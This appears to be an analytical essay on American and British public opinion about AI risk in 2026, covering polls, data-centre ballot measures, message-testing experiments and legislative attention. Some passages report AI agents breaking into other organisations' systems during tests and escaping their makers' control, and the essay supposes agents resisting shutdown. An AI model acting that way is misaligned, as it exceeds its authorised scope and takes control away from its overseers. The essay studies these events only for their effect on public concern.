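Surveys of voters in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which the Democrats won control of Congress, appear to contradict each other on how much AI mattered. In a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, with 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also describes data centres as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

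Most of the contradiction comes from how the pollsters asked the question. Voters can call every issue crucial when they rate them one at a time, but not when they have to choose one. Head Topics' *Exit Polls Reveal Economy And Affordability Driven Democratic Victory* reports that 89% of voters rated affordability as crucial or major, 74% the war with Iran and 56% data centres. When voters picked the single most important issue facing the country, 39% chose the economy, 32% the state of democracy and 14% immigration, which left 15% for everything else. Only 2% chose the Iran war as their top priority in Navigator's choose-one question in May, compared with the 74% who rated it crucial or major in November. The two polls covered different voters at different stages of the war, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

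The same caution applies to surveys that ask about AI directly. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters consider it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, but respondents can want such a plan without giving up anything else.

Some commentators think the choose-one figures understate how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC News poll from October, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that practically nobody would have given that answer in 2024. The article adds that people object to data centres mainly because they fear higher electricity prices, so some of the anger counts as worry about the cost of living. This is a fair point about data centres,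 but it does not show that voters prioritise catastrophic risk, because people who fear extinction would not express that fear as concern about electricity bills.

Mills reports that voters also decided 41 local ballot contests related to data centres, and opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. These places were not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where a dispute already exists. But in the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters nationwide said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Low salience matters much less on a ballot measure than in a race between candidates, because people voting on the measure decide the issue directly and don't have to weigh it against inflation.

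People had mostly local reasons for opposing data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 adults in which opponents explained their reasons in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers, and one of these respondents wanted AI "proven safe" before any large-scale deployment. Any answers motivated by fear of catastrophe are probably in that 13%.

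It is less clear whether the issue won votes for Democrats. In the same survey, people who opposed data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and a link remained after the researchers took party, ideology and demographics into account. But President Trump had loudly supported data centres, so some people may have opposed them because they already disliked him. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, so Democrats could not stand out by attacking them. In the model of issue voting, that makes d close to zero, so the issue does not affect the choice between the candidates, however strongly voters feel about it.

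## Whether other AI harms have displaced the catastrophic ones

Most of the evidence suggests that people took up new worries about AI without dropping their fear of catastrophe. It can look as if worries about water and electricity have replaced that fear, because American voters rejected data centres in one local ballot after another in November 2026, three years after the extinction warnings of 2023. Hardly any of those voters, though, said that AI had driven their vote.

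### Displacement and addition

Climate researchers use the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity to worry, so a recession or a war makes them worry less about climate change even though the danger hasn't fallen. If the hypothesis holds for AI, a mother who starts to worry about her son's chatbot will worry less about superintelligence.

Worry about other AI harms might also make her take the extinction warnings more seriously. If a company can't stop its chatbot from harming teenagers, she may doubt that it could control something far more capable.

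One more term in the model of inflow and forgetting covers both possibilities. Let B be the percentage of people who worry about a rival harm, and k the number of points that each point of B adds to catastrophic concern per month:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = s - \lambda A + kB$$

The coefficient k is negative if worry about other harms displaces worry about extinction, and positive if it adds to it. Setting the left side to zero gives a floor of (s + kB)/λ, so when B rises by ΔB, the floor moves by kΔB/λ. In the strictest version of the pool hypothesis, every newly worried person drops another worry. Then k equals −λ, and a ten-point rise in worry about jobs eventually lowers worry about extinction by ten points.

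### Worry about jobs since 2023

Among the competing worries about AI, job loss has the best polling record. According to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, the share of American workers who fear this varied between 13% and 17% until 2021 and reached 22% in 2023. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, puts the share at 27%, seven points higher than a year earlier. Gallup's question is about technology in general, but Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks employed people specifically about AI and has found a similar pattern. The table adds two questions from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and, for comparison, YouGov's series on extinction.

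| Share of Americans who | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| are concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 45% (April) |
| are concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (Quinnipiac, workers) | 24% (May) | 21% (April) | 30% (March) |
| worry that technology will make their own job obsolete (Gallup, workers) | 22% | about 20% | 27% |
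| expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years (Gallup) | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% |

Fear of extinction moved with these worries, whereas if they had displaced it, it would have fallen as they rose. It dropped by nine points between April 2023 and March 2025, but none of the other four series was higher in 2025 than in 2023. Over the following year, every series in the table rose. Quinnipiac's measure gained nine points, so under the strict pool hypothesis fear of extinction should have fallen from 37% towards 28%, but it had risen to 45% by April 2026.

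The small dips in job worry between 2023 and 2025 may be due to chance, but the later rise almost certainly isn't. Even with only 600 workers in each Quinnipiac poll, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly five or six points, which is smaller than the rise.

These trends are evidence against strong displacement, but they can't rule out weak displacement, because s was changing too. An increase in AI news could have raised every worry at once and hidden a small negative k. Worries about AI also compete with worries about other things, so inflation or a war could have displaced some of the fear of extinction in 2024 without showing up in any of these series.

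The claim that other AI harms have drawn concern away from catastrophic ones has some truth in relative terms. In spring 2023, the share of Americans who feared extinction was nearly twice the share of workers who feared for their own job. Three years later, it was one and a half times as large, because job worry had grown past its 2023 level while fear of extinction had only returned to its own. People who follow the AI debate could easily mistake this for a loss of interest in catastrophe. But fear of extinction hasn't shrunk relative to general pessimism about AI. The ratio of YouGov's extinction figure to Gallup's "more harm than good" figure was 1.15 in both 2023 and 2026.

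Worry about jobs also has a cause separate from talk of extinction. Makridis (2026), in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, reports that people who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as people who use it a few times a month or year. This may be because frequent users hold the jobs that AI threatens most. Still, AI use is spreading. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University Poll that they never use AI tools fell from 33% to 27% in a year. Job worry would therefore probably have risen even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

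### Data centres, children, deepfakes and privacy

Most other AI harms have been polled only once. Gallup first asked about data centres in March 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed building one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and that share has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

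This opposition seems to come mainly from worry about the environment, which is much older than AI. Among people who worry about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who don't. Worry about the cost and availability of energy made far less difference, with 73% of those who worry opposed and 65% of those who don't. Opponents gave Gallup much the same reasons as opponents gave in the August poll before the midterms, and half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy.

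Worry about children and relationships is at least as common as worry about jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. In Britain, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the first wave of a new tracking survey, found that 69% of the public worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI. King's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42% of British adults deliberately limit their use of AI, largely for privacy and security reasons.

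Travis M., in *Study Report*, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about each of 16 possible problems with AI. Misinformation, including deepfakes, ranked highest, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control and job losses. Superintelligence was in a broad middle group. Data centres and children's access to inappropriate content became prominent issues while the study was under way, so the list already looked dated when the results came out.

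None of these readings can show whether worry about deepfakes or harm to children has risen since 2023, let alone whether it has reduced fear of extinction.

### Experiments on distraction

Experiments can isolate the effect of one worry on another. The best known, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tests a common complaint from critics of the extinction warnings, that talk of doomsday draws attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation.

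They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. Every other participant saw five, with short lead texts, about either existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

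The table gives the difference between people who read the existential headlines and the control group, in points on the scale. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The last column therefore gives P values adjusted for the number of tests. A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

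| Outcome | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
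| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Headlines about extinction strengthened people's belief that AI could cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably change what people thought of immediate harms. The only sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which did not recur in Study 3. The average across the two studies, estimated using the unadjusted P values, is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.2. A small distraction effect on this one measure remains possible, but it would hardly matter in practice.

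*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post about the paper, goes further by arguing that extinction warnings clearly increase concern about immediate harms, since explaining one danger of a thing rarely makes its other dangers seem smaller. This is a sensible starting assumption, but there is little evidence for it. Study 1 supports it, and the effects in Study 3 are positive but could easily be due to chance.

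Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about catastrophic risks reduces concern about immediate harms. Their results therefore don't show whether job losses or deepfakes have displaced concern about extinction since 2023. A commenter on the LessWrong post points this out and asks for research on the reverse effect. The public data could provide an initial answer, since one group in the experiment read only about immediate risks, but the effects reported in the article are those of the existential headlines. Participants also answered the questionnaire right after reading five headlines, which is a poor approximation of three years of news.

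The correlations in the Clearer Thinking study by Travis M. are weaker evidence than they seem that new worries about AI add to old ones rather than displace them. All 16 worries correlated positively with one another, at 0.48 on average, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. So people who worry about AI taking jobs also tend to worry about superintelligence. But this could partly be because some people choose high numbers on any scale. More importantly, each person may have a limited capacity for worry that is larger in some people than in others. An anxious person would then score high on everything and yet worry less about one danger when another arrived. Only a survey that interviews the same people repeatedly could show whether this happens.

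Displacement is more plausible for attention than for worry, because committee time and front-page space are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. On attention too, scholars have mostly looked at whether concern about catastrophe draws attention away from AI's immediate harms, and they have found little evidence that it does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines this distraction argument premise by premise and calls it largely unsupported, because attention to current harms held steady or grew while extinction was in the news. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the argument himself, has said publicly that he was wrong. He thinks the AI safety and AI ethics camps have often benefited from each other's work,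 even though they mostly refuse to cooperate.

### The case for leading with concrete harms

Campaigners disagree about whether to appeal to these other worries. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, think anyone who wants public pressure for AI regulation should talk about jobs and children and leave extinction aside. They give three psychological reasons: people push away reminders of their own death; people underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI that rapidly improves itself sounds far-fetched; and people remember and care about things they can connect with their own lives, which nobody can do with a takeover by superintelligence.

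The paper also cites internet searches for "AI regulation". The pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit produced little interest in the phrase. Searches rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

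This method forces a choice, so one theme has to finish last even if all six would move people. It also relies on people predicting what they would do. In focus groups, the same researchers found that people who care deeply about jobs rarely connect the danger to politics and often think it is up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore produce less action than the ranking implies.

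Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, has tried to measure action more directly. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, describes a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern and almost non-existent activism, and proposes petition signatures as one outcome measure. In the group's preregistered randomised trial of March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored highest, at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

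The index appears to be relative to the top scorer, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act on extinction, and we can't use it to calculate how many signatures a campaign would lose by choosing that subject. The order also depends partly on the news. Anger about child safety rose sharply in the participants' written answers during the week when the scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok was at its height. Even so, extinction came last in two experiments that used different methods in different countries, and I expect it would in a third.

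### Whether support would transfer

Nobody has shown that a campaign about jobs or electricity, even a successful one, can turn its support into policy on catastrophic risk. A member of Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that existing protests against AI were scattered and local, "addressing specific harms rather than the larger systemic risks AI poses".

Each concrete harm has its own remedy, which may leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. A town that objects to a data centre's water use will be content if the developer recycles the water or builds in the next county. Workers may accept retraining or a basic income. ControlAI's objection to half-measures applies here. One commenter on the LessWrong post shares it, and expects people who think a short-term harm is the real problem with AI to accept more powerful systems that don't cause that harm.

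The objection is more serious for some policies than for others. Independent testing before release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would help with both chatbots that endanger children and systems that evade control, so a parent's support for them is as useful as support from someone worried about catastrophe. A moratorium on data centres might slightly slow the training of frontier models as a side effect, at least until developers build elsewhere. But concern about electricity bills gives people no reason to demand an international ban on superintelligence.

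The closest experimental evidence concerns energy. Brodeur found in an online experiment that negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidising AI-enabled technology. This suggests that a warning about one harm can change people's views on policy, but only on policy connected with that harm. Campaigners need an experiment that shows some people a message about jobs and others a message about extinction, then asks both groups about a ban or a mandatory halt. If the jobs message raised support for a halt as much as the extinction message did, the objection would be much weaker.

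Extinction may be a weak theme partly because of how people present it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that stories with an identifiable victim raised concern because they were more vivid, and that the most compelling one was about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. Such a weapon could kill a very large number of people, so it is as much a catastrophic risk as an AI takeover is. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about existential risk in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

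However, vivid writing didn't make every theme in that test effective. One of the weakest messages was a very short story about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, and the researchers concluded that the subject of a message mattered more than its style. Vivid writing may increase people's concern more than their willingness to act.

### Misuse or autonomous agents

The nerve agent also raises the question of what people have in mind when they tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Of those polled, 52% chose people and 33% chose agents, while 2% volunteered that there would be no harm and 12% gave no opinion. The poll followed months of news about agents that had broken out of their makers'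 control, so one might have expected more people to choose agents.

Travis M.'s ranking from a year earlier fits this result. The top three worries (misinformation, scams and authoritarian control) all involve people using AI against other people, while superintelligence and the gradual handover of control to machines ranked lower. Most people are more familiar with scammers and dictators than with software that pursues its own goals.

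Much of the concern in the extinction polls may therefore be fear of what people will do with AI. This is still concern about catastrophe if respondents are thinking of engineered plagues, but it leads to different demands than fear of the AI itself. People who fear terrorists will want companies to screen users and withhold dangerous knowledge, but may be happy for a trusted government to build the most powerful system it can. A campaign to ban superintelligence would have to persuade them that a well-intentioned owner would not make the system safe. It can already count on people who fear the system itself, because they will want nobody to build it.

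## What accidents and warnings in 2026 did to public opinion

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and researchers inside the industry said publicly that AI might kill everyone. If progress in AI is enough to renew concern, concern should have risen then. The few polls that asked the same question before and after found little change in how Americans saw AI, although the polls were too small to rule out a modest rise in concern.

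The main events were:

- 11–13 July: During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.
- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
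- Early September: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked there, put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.
- 12 September: Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

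### The same questions before and after

The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI's impact on society is negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll that ended on 20 September, the highest since the pollster began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points, so the true change could be anything from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise.

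The July break-ins were already public when people answered the August poll, so this comparison mainly tests the effect of the September warnings. Quinnipiac's March and September polls cover both the break-ins and the warnings. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*), compared with 53% in September. The share who expected more good than harm was 34% both times, so many people could still have changed their minds. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults in March and 1,202 in September (the September figure is from Cumhuriyet, *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*). With samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference is about four points, or perhaps five after weighting, so a true rise of more than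 about three points is unlikely.

If both questions measure general pessimism about AI, the two changes average to a rise of half a point, with a margin of error of about three points. Not having heard the news is unlikely to explain such a small change. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some were probably exaggerating, but the story had clearly reached far beyond people who follow technology.

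Neither question mentions catastrophe, however, and both miss changes among people who were already pessimistic. Someone who expected AI to do more harm than good in March because she worried about her job, but feared for her children's lives by September, would have given Quinnipiac the same answer both times. YouGov's question about the end of the human race would be a better test. Its September results for liberals and conservatives suggest a national figure near 50%, compared with 45% in April, but that estimate is rough, and sampling error alone could produce a five-point difference.

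Public concern about AI was already rising before the first break-in. In mid-June, London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reported that half of Americans feared they or someone in their household could lose a job because of AI. Roser notes that in Pew's surveys, people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026. A small rise between August and September might just continue that trend.

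Detecting a small effect would take much bigger polls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point rise, a pollster would need to interview about 4,000 people before the event and 4,000 after it, and more to make up for weighting. The 2026 polls are evidence against a large jump but provide little evidence about a small one. It is still reasonable to look for a large jump, because concern about extinction rose by seven points in YouGov's polls between December 2024 and June 2025, without any accident comparable to the Hugging Face breach.

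Nobody knows whether even a small rise lasted, because neither Reuters/Ipsos nor Quinnipiac appears to have published new results for its question in November or December. New results might not have settled the matter, since any decline could have been too small to detect. Even with a half-life of six months, the shortest estimated earlier from YouGov's series, a three-point rise in September would have shrunk by less than one point by December.

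### Why the autumn's one-off polls can't show a change

Many of the alarming figures from that autumn come from questions with no earlier results to compare them with. Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears is one example. In October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that fears about AI had entered the top ten for the first time, with harm to the political process third and harm to the economy seventh. The survey had never included questions specifically about AI before, so those fears could not have made the top ten in an earlier year, however common they were. The ranking was also not a reaction to what happened in September, because Chapman's interviews took place from 7 to 21 April, before any of the events listed above, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*.

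Stringing together polls from different firms is no better. These four all asked Americans about AI and human survival in 2026:

| Date | Answer counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 May–3 June (The Argument, registered voters) | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Published 16 September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | about two-thirds |
| Published 30 September (Quinnipiac) | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
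| 9–13 October (ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos) | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

The second figure comes from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and the last from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The four figures are much more likely to differ because of question wording than because fear nearly tripled over the summer and then more than halved within weeks. For example, "at least a moderate risk" includes everyone who would say "high".

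News reports sometimes describe a trend that the poll can't support. In September, the AP-NORC Center found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that the risk of AI escaping human control "has been emerging as a more pressing concern". That may well be true, but the pollster's own summary, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), gives no earlier figure for comparison. The only poll from November, of 1,800 Russians, is also a single reading. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 59% thought fears of losing control of AI were justified and 31% thought they were exaggerated. Worry was highest among older Russians, unlike in America, where young people are the most worried.

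For measuring change, a series of mediocre polls is more useful than one excellent poll. Roser excludes polls whose participants sign themselves up, because such polls can be wildly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. But if a panel's bias stays about the same from one wave to the next, it cancels out when we subtract the first result from the second.

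### The hope that an accident will wake people up

People who work on catastrophic AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an accident that does limited harm but reveals a danger that could later do far more. They disagree about whether such accidents help.

On the hopeful view, an accident makes the danger easier to picture. Jain and Yank-Jacobs expect opinion on AI to move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. After an accident, people who propose an expensive rule no longer have to convince others that the danger exists, and their opponents have to explain why it won't happen again. For a while, governments may accept measures they would have dismissed a month earlier, provided somebody has already drafted them. On this view, building awareness in advance is useful even if it fades somewhat, because people who have heard the warning will recognise the accident when it comes.

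The pessimistic view is that an accident can mean several things, and people will choose the meaning that asks least of them. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that AI companies are losing control of their systems and an 80% chance that they are merely careless with their tests. Then she hears about a break-in. If she considers a break-in 90% likely in the first case and 60% likely in the second, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new probability that the companies are losing control:

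$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 27\%$$

Her estimate has moved by seven points. If she had thought carelessness would produce such a break-in only 10% of the time, the same news would have raised her estimate from 20% to 69%. Each response is reasonable given the belief she started with. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened in badly configured tests, so carelessness is an easy explanation.

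People can also accept that an accident was serious but connect it with a different danger than researchers do. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. The agents had hacked into systems, and people who worry about hacking will want better computer security, but researchers were more troubled that the agents had acted outside their makers' control. Like Quinnipiac's poll, the September survey of 2,051 adults in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found more fear of people misusing AI than of AI acting on its own, though most Americans feared both. None of these questions has an earlier wave for comparison, so the summer's events may have made people more worried about AI acting on its own, but they did not make it the leading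 fear.

Even a clear accident may lead only to a weak measure that makes people feel the problem has been dealt with. ControlAI objects to half-measures for this reason, and its objection is stronger when attention is short-lived, because another chance to act may not come for a while.

### What 2026 adds to the argument

Large majorities of Americans supported strong measures that autumn. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. It also found that 30% would stop the development of powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% would slow it down. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad one. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These results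 look like the open window that the hopeful view predicts.

However, the accidents probably didn't open it. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an earlier round of research in which people supported six different policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The policies included a "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis and stronger export controls on AI chips. If people who aren't worried about catastrophe already support a kill switch, a frightening accident isn't needed to win them over. These policies lack urgency, and the events of 2026 added very little at most, since still only 1% of respondents named technology in September when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem.

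The warnings also came from people whom much of the public distrusts. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In its first round, Engagious told people they should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried, which was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In YouGov's series too, concern about extinction has risen since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. People will discount an executive's warning if they suspect that he is boasting about his product or asking for rules that would hurt his competitors, even though he has money to lose if governments act on it.

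The accidents may have affected insiders more than the public. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all spoke out within two months of the July break-ins, and The Straits Times notes that politicians as far apart as Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, had called for federal action. They may have had other reasons, since AI systems were becoming more capable over the same months. As of late September, their statements had led to little action in Washington, partly because the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

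Overall, the evidence from 2026 slightly supports the pessimists. The accidents were mild for warning shots. Nobody is reported to have died in the July break-ins, and most people have never used Hugging Face, so few would have noticed any effect on their own lives. The accidents changed few minds, which is weak evidence about what a deadly one would do, but it does count against any plan that relies on small accidents to build public pressure gradually.

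### Do repeated accidents alarm people or accustom them?

In the model of inflow and forgetting, each event adds J points of concern. If people get used to accidents, each one adds less than the one before. Suppose it adds a fraction r as much. The total that all accidents can ever add, even before any forgetting, is then

$$J + rJ + r^2J + \dots = \frac{J}{1-r}$$

If the first accident raises concern by 12 points (J) and each later one adds half as much as the one before (r = 0.5), all the accidents together add at most 24 points. Because people also keep forgetting, concern eventually falls back to the level that ordinary news and advocacy maintain, however many more accidents of the same kind occur. If each accident instead makes people more sensitive to the next, r is above 1 and every accident adds more than the last, until nearly everyone is worried.

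Getting used to accidents can be reasonable. After the first break-in, the senator in the example may expect more of them whether the companies are careless or losing control, so she would learn little from the second. She would learn more from a different kind of accident, such as agents resisting an attempt to shut them down. If many people reason as she does, ten more break-ins like those of July will change public opinion less than one accident that carelessness can't easily explain.

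To estimate r, a pollster would have to ask the same question shortly after each accident. The Reuters/Ipsos series comes closest to this. Its September figure was the highest since March, and if people had begun to get used to the accidents, it would more likely have stayed flat or fallen. But the rise was within the margin of error, and it followed warnings from researchers and executives, which people may get used to at a different rate than break-ins. Quinnipiac's flat result can't be used to estimate r, because people might have got used to the accidents, been alarmed and then forgotten, or never reacted.

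Using AI often might also make people less afraid of it, although the evidence conflicts. In Chapman's survey, 46% of people who used AI at least once a week were afraid of it harming the political process, compared with 55% of people who never used it. But in YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users were more concerned about extinction. The two surveys asked about different harms three years apart, and people who already dislike AI may avoid using it. Someone who is comfortable using a chatbot for emails can still be shocked when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records.

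More accidents may already have tested this. After the midterms, Sanders listed recent incidents in a statement that NDTV Profit's *'AI Is A National Emergency'* reproduces. He said that Australia's prime minister had revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system, and that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said Britain suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Sanders was arguing for immediate legislation, so these claims need checking against the original statements. If Burnham's count is right, Britain would be a good place to study how repeated incidents affect opinion. YouGov found growing worry about AI there in September. If it repeated the same questions after a winter of frequent attacks, a further rise would suggest alarm, while a fall would suggest that Britons were getting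 used to them.

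## How much attention legislators have given to catastrophic AI risk

By the end of 2026, members of Congress had proposed bills to ban superintelligence, to let the government halt a dangerous AI model and to make companies build a way to shut their systems down. Congress has passed none of them. Its attention to catastrophic risk has become more specific since the Senate hearing of May 2023, but the amount of attention is hard to judge because most researchers count how often legislators deal with AI of any kind.

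### Counting AI and counting catastrophe

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) publishes the best-known figures. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The previous edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), reports that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose 21.3%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024.

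Neither series separates out catastrophic risk. If 10% of the mentions in 2023 and 8% in 2024 concerned catastrophe, for example, the number of such mentions would have fallen from about 156 to 151 while the total rose by a fifth. The 2026 edition sorts witnesses into 12 subjects, but catastrophic risk is not one of them. From 2017 to 2025, 113 witnesses spoke about general AI governance and 74 about national security and defence, and a witness who warned of extinction could be in either group.

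The rules for counting mentions make this attention even harder to measure. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted an event once, however many speakers brought up artificial intelligence, and ignored the abbreviation "AI". Under that rule, an afternoon's debate on human extinction counts the same as a passing remark about crop-spraying drones. The report also called the Congress of 2019 and 2020 the most AI-focused in history, with 173 pieces of legislation that dealt with AI or mentioned it. That Congress ended more than two years before the extinction statement, so the count can be high even when legislators say very little about catastrophe.

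Shares of speeches are more informative than totals because some parliaments talk more than others. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments. They searched for words related to AI and automation in each language, then had a language model pick out the speeches that connected the technology with work. Speeches on AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, and the share of those that connected the technology with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%.

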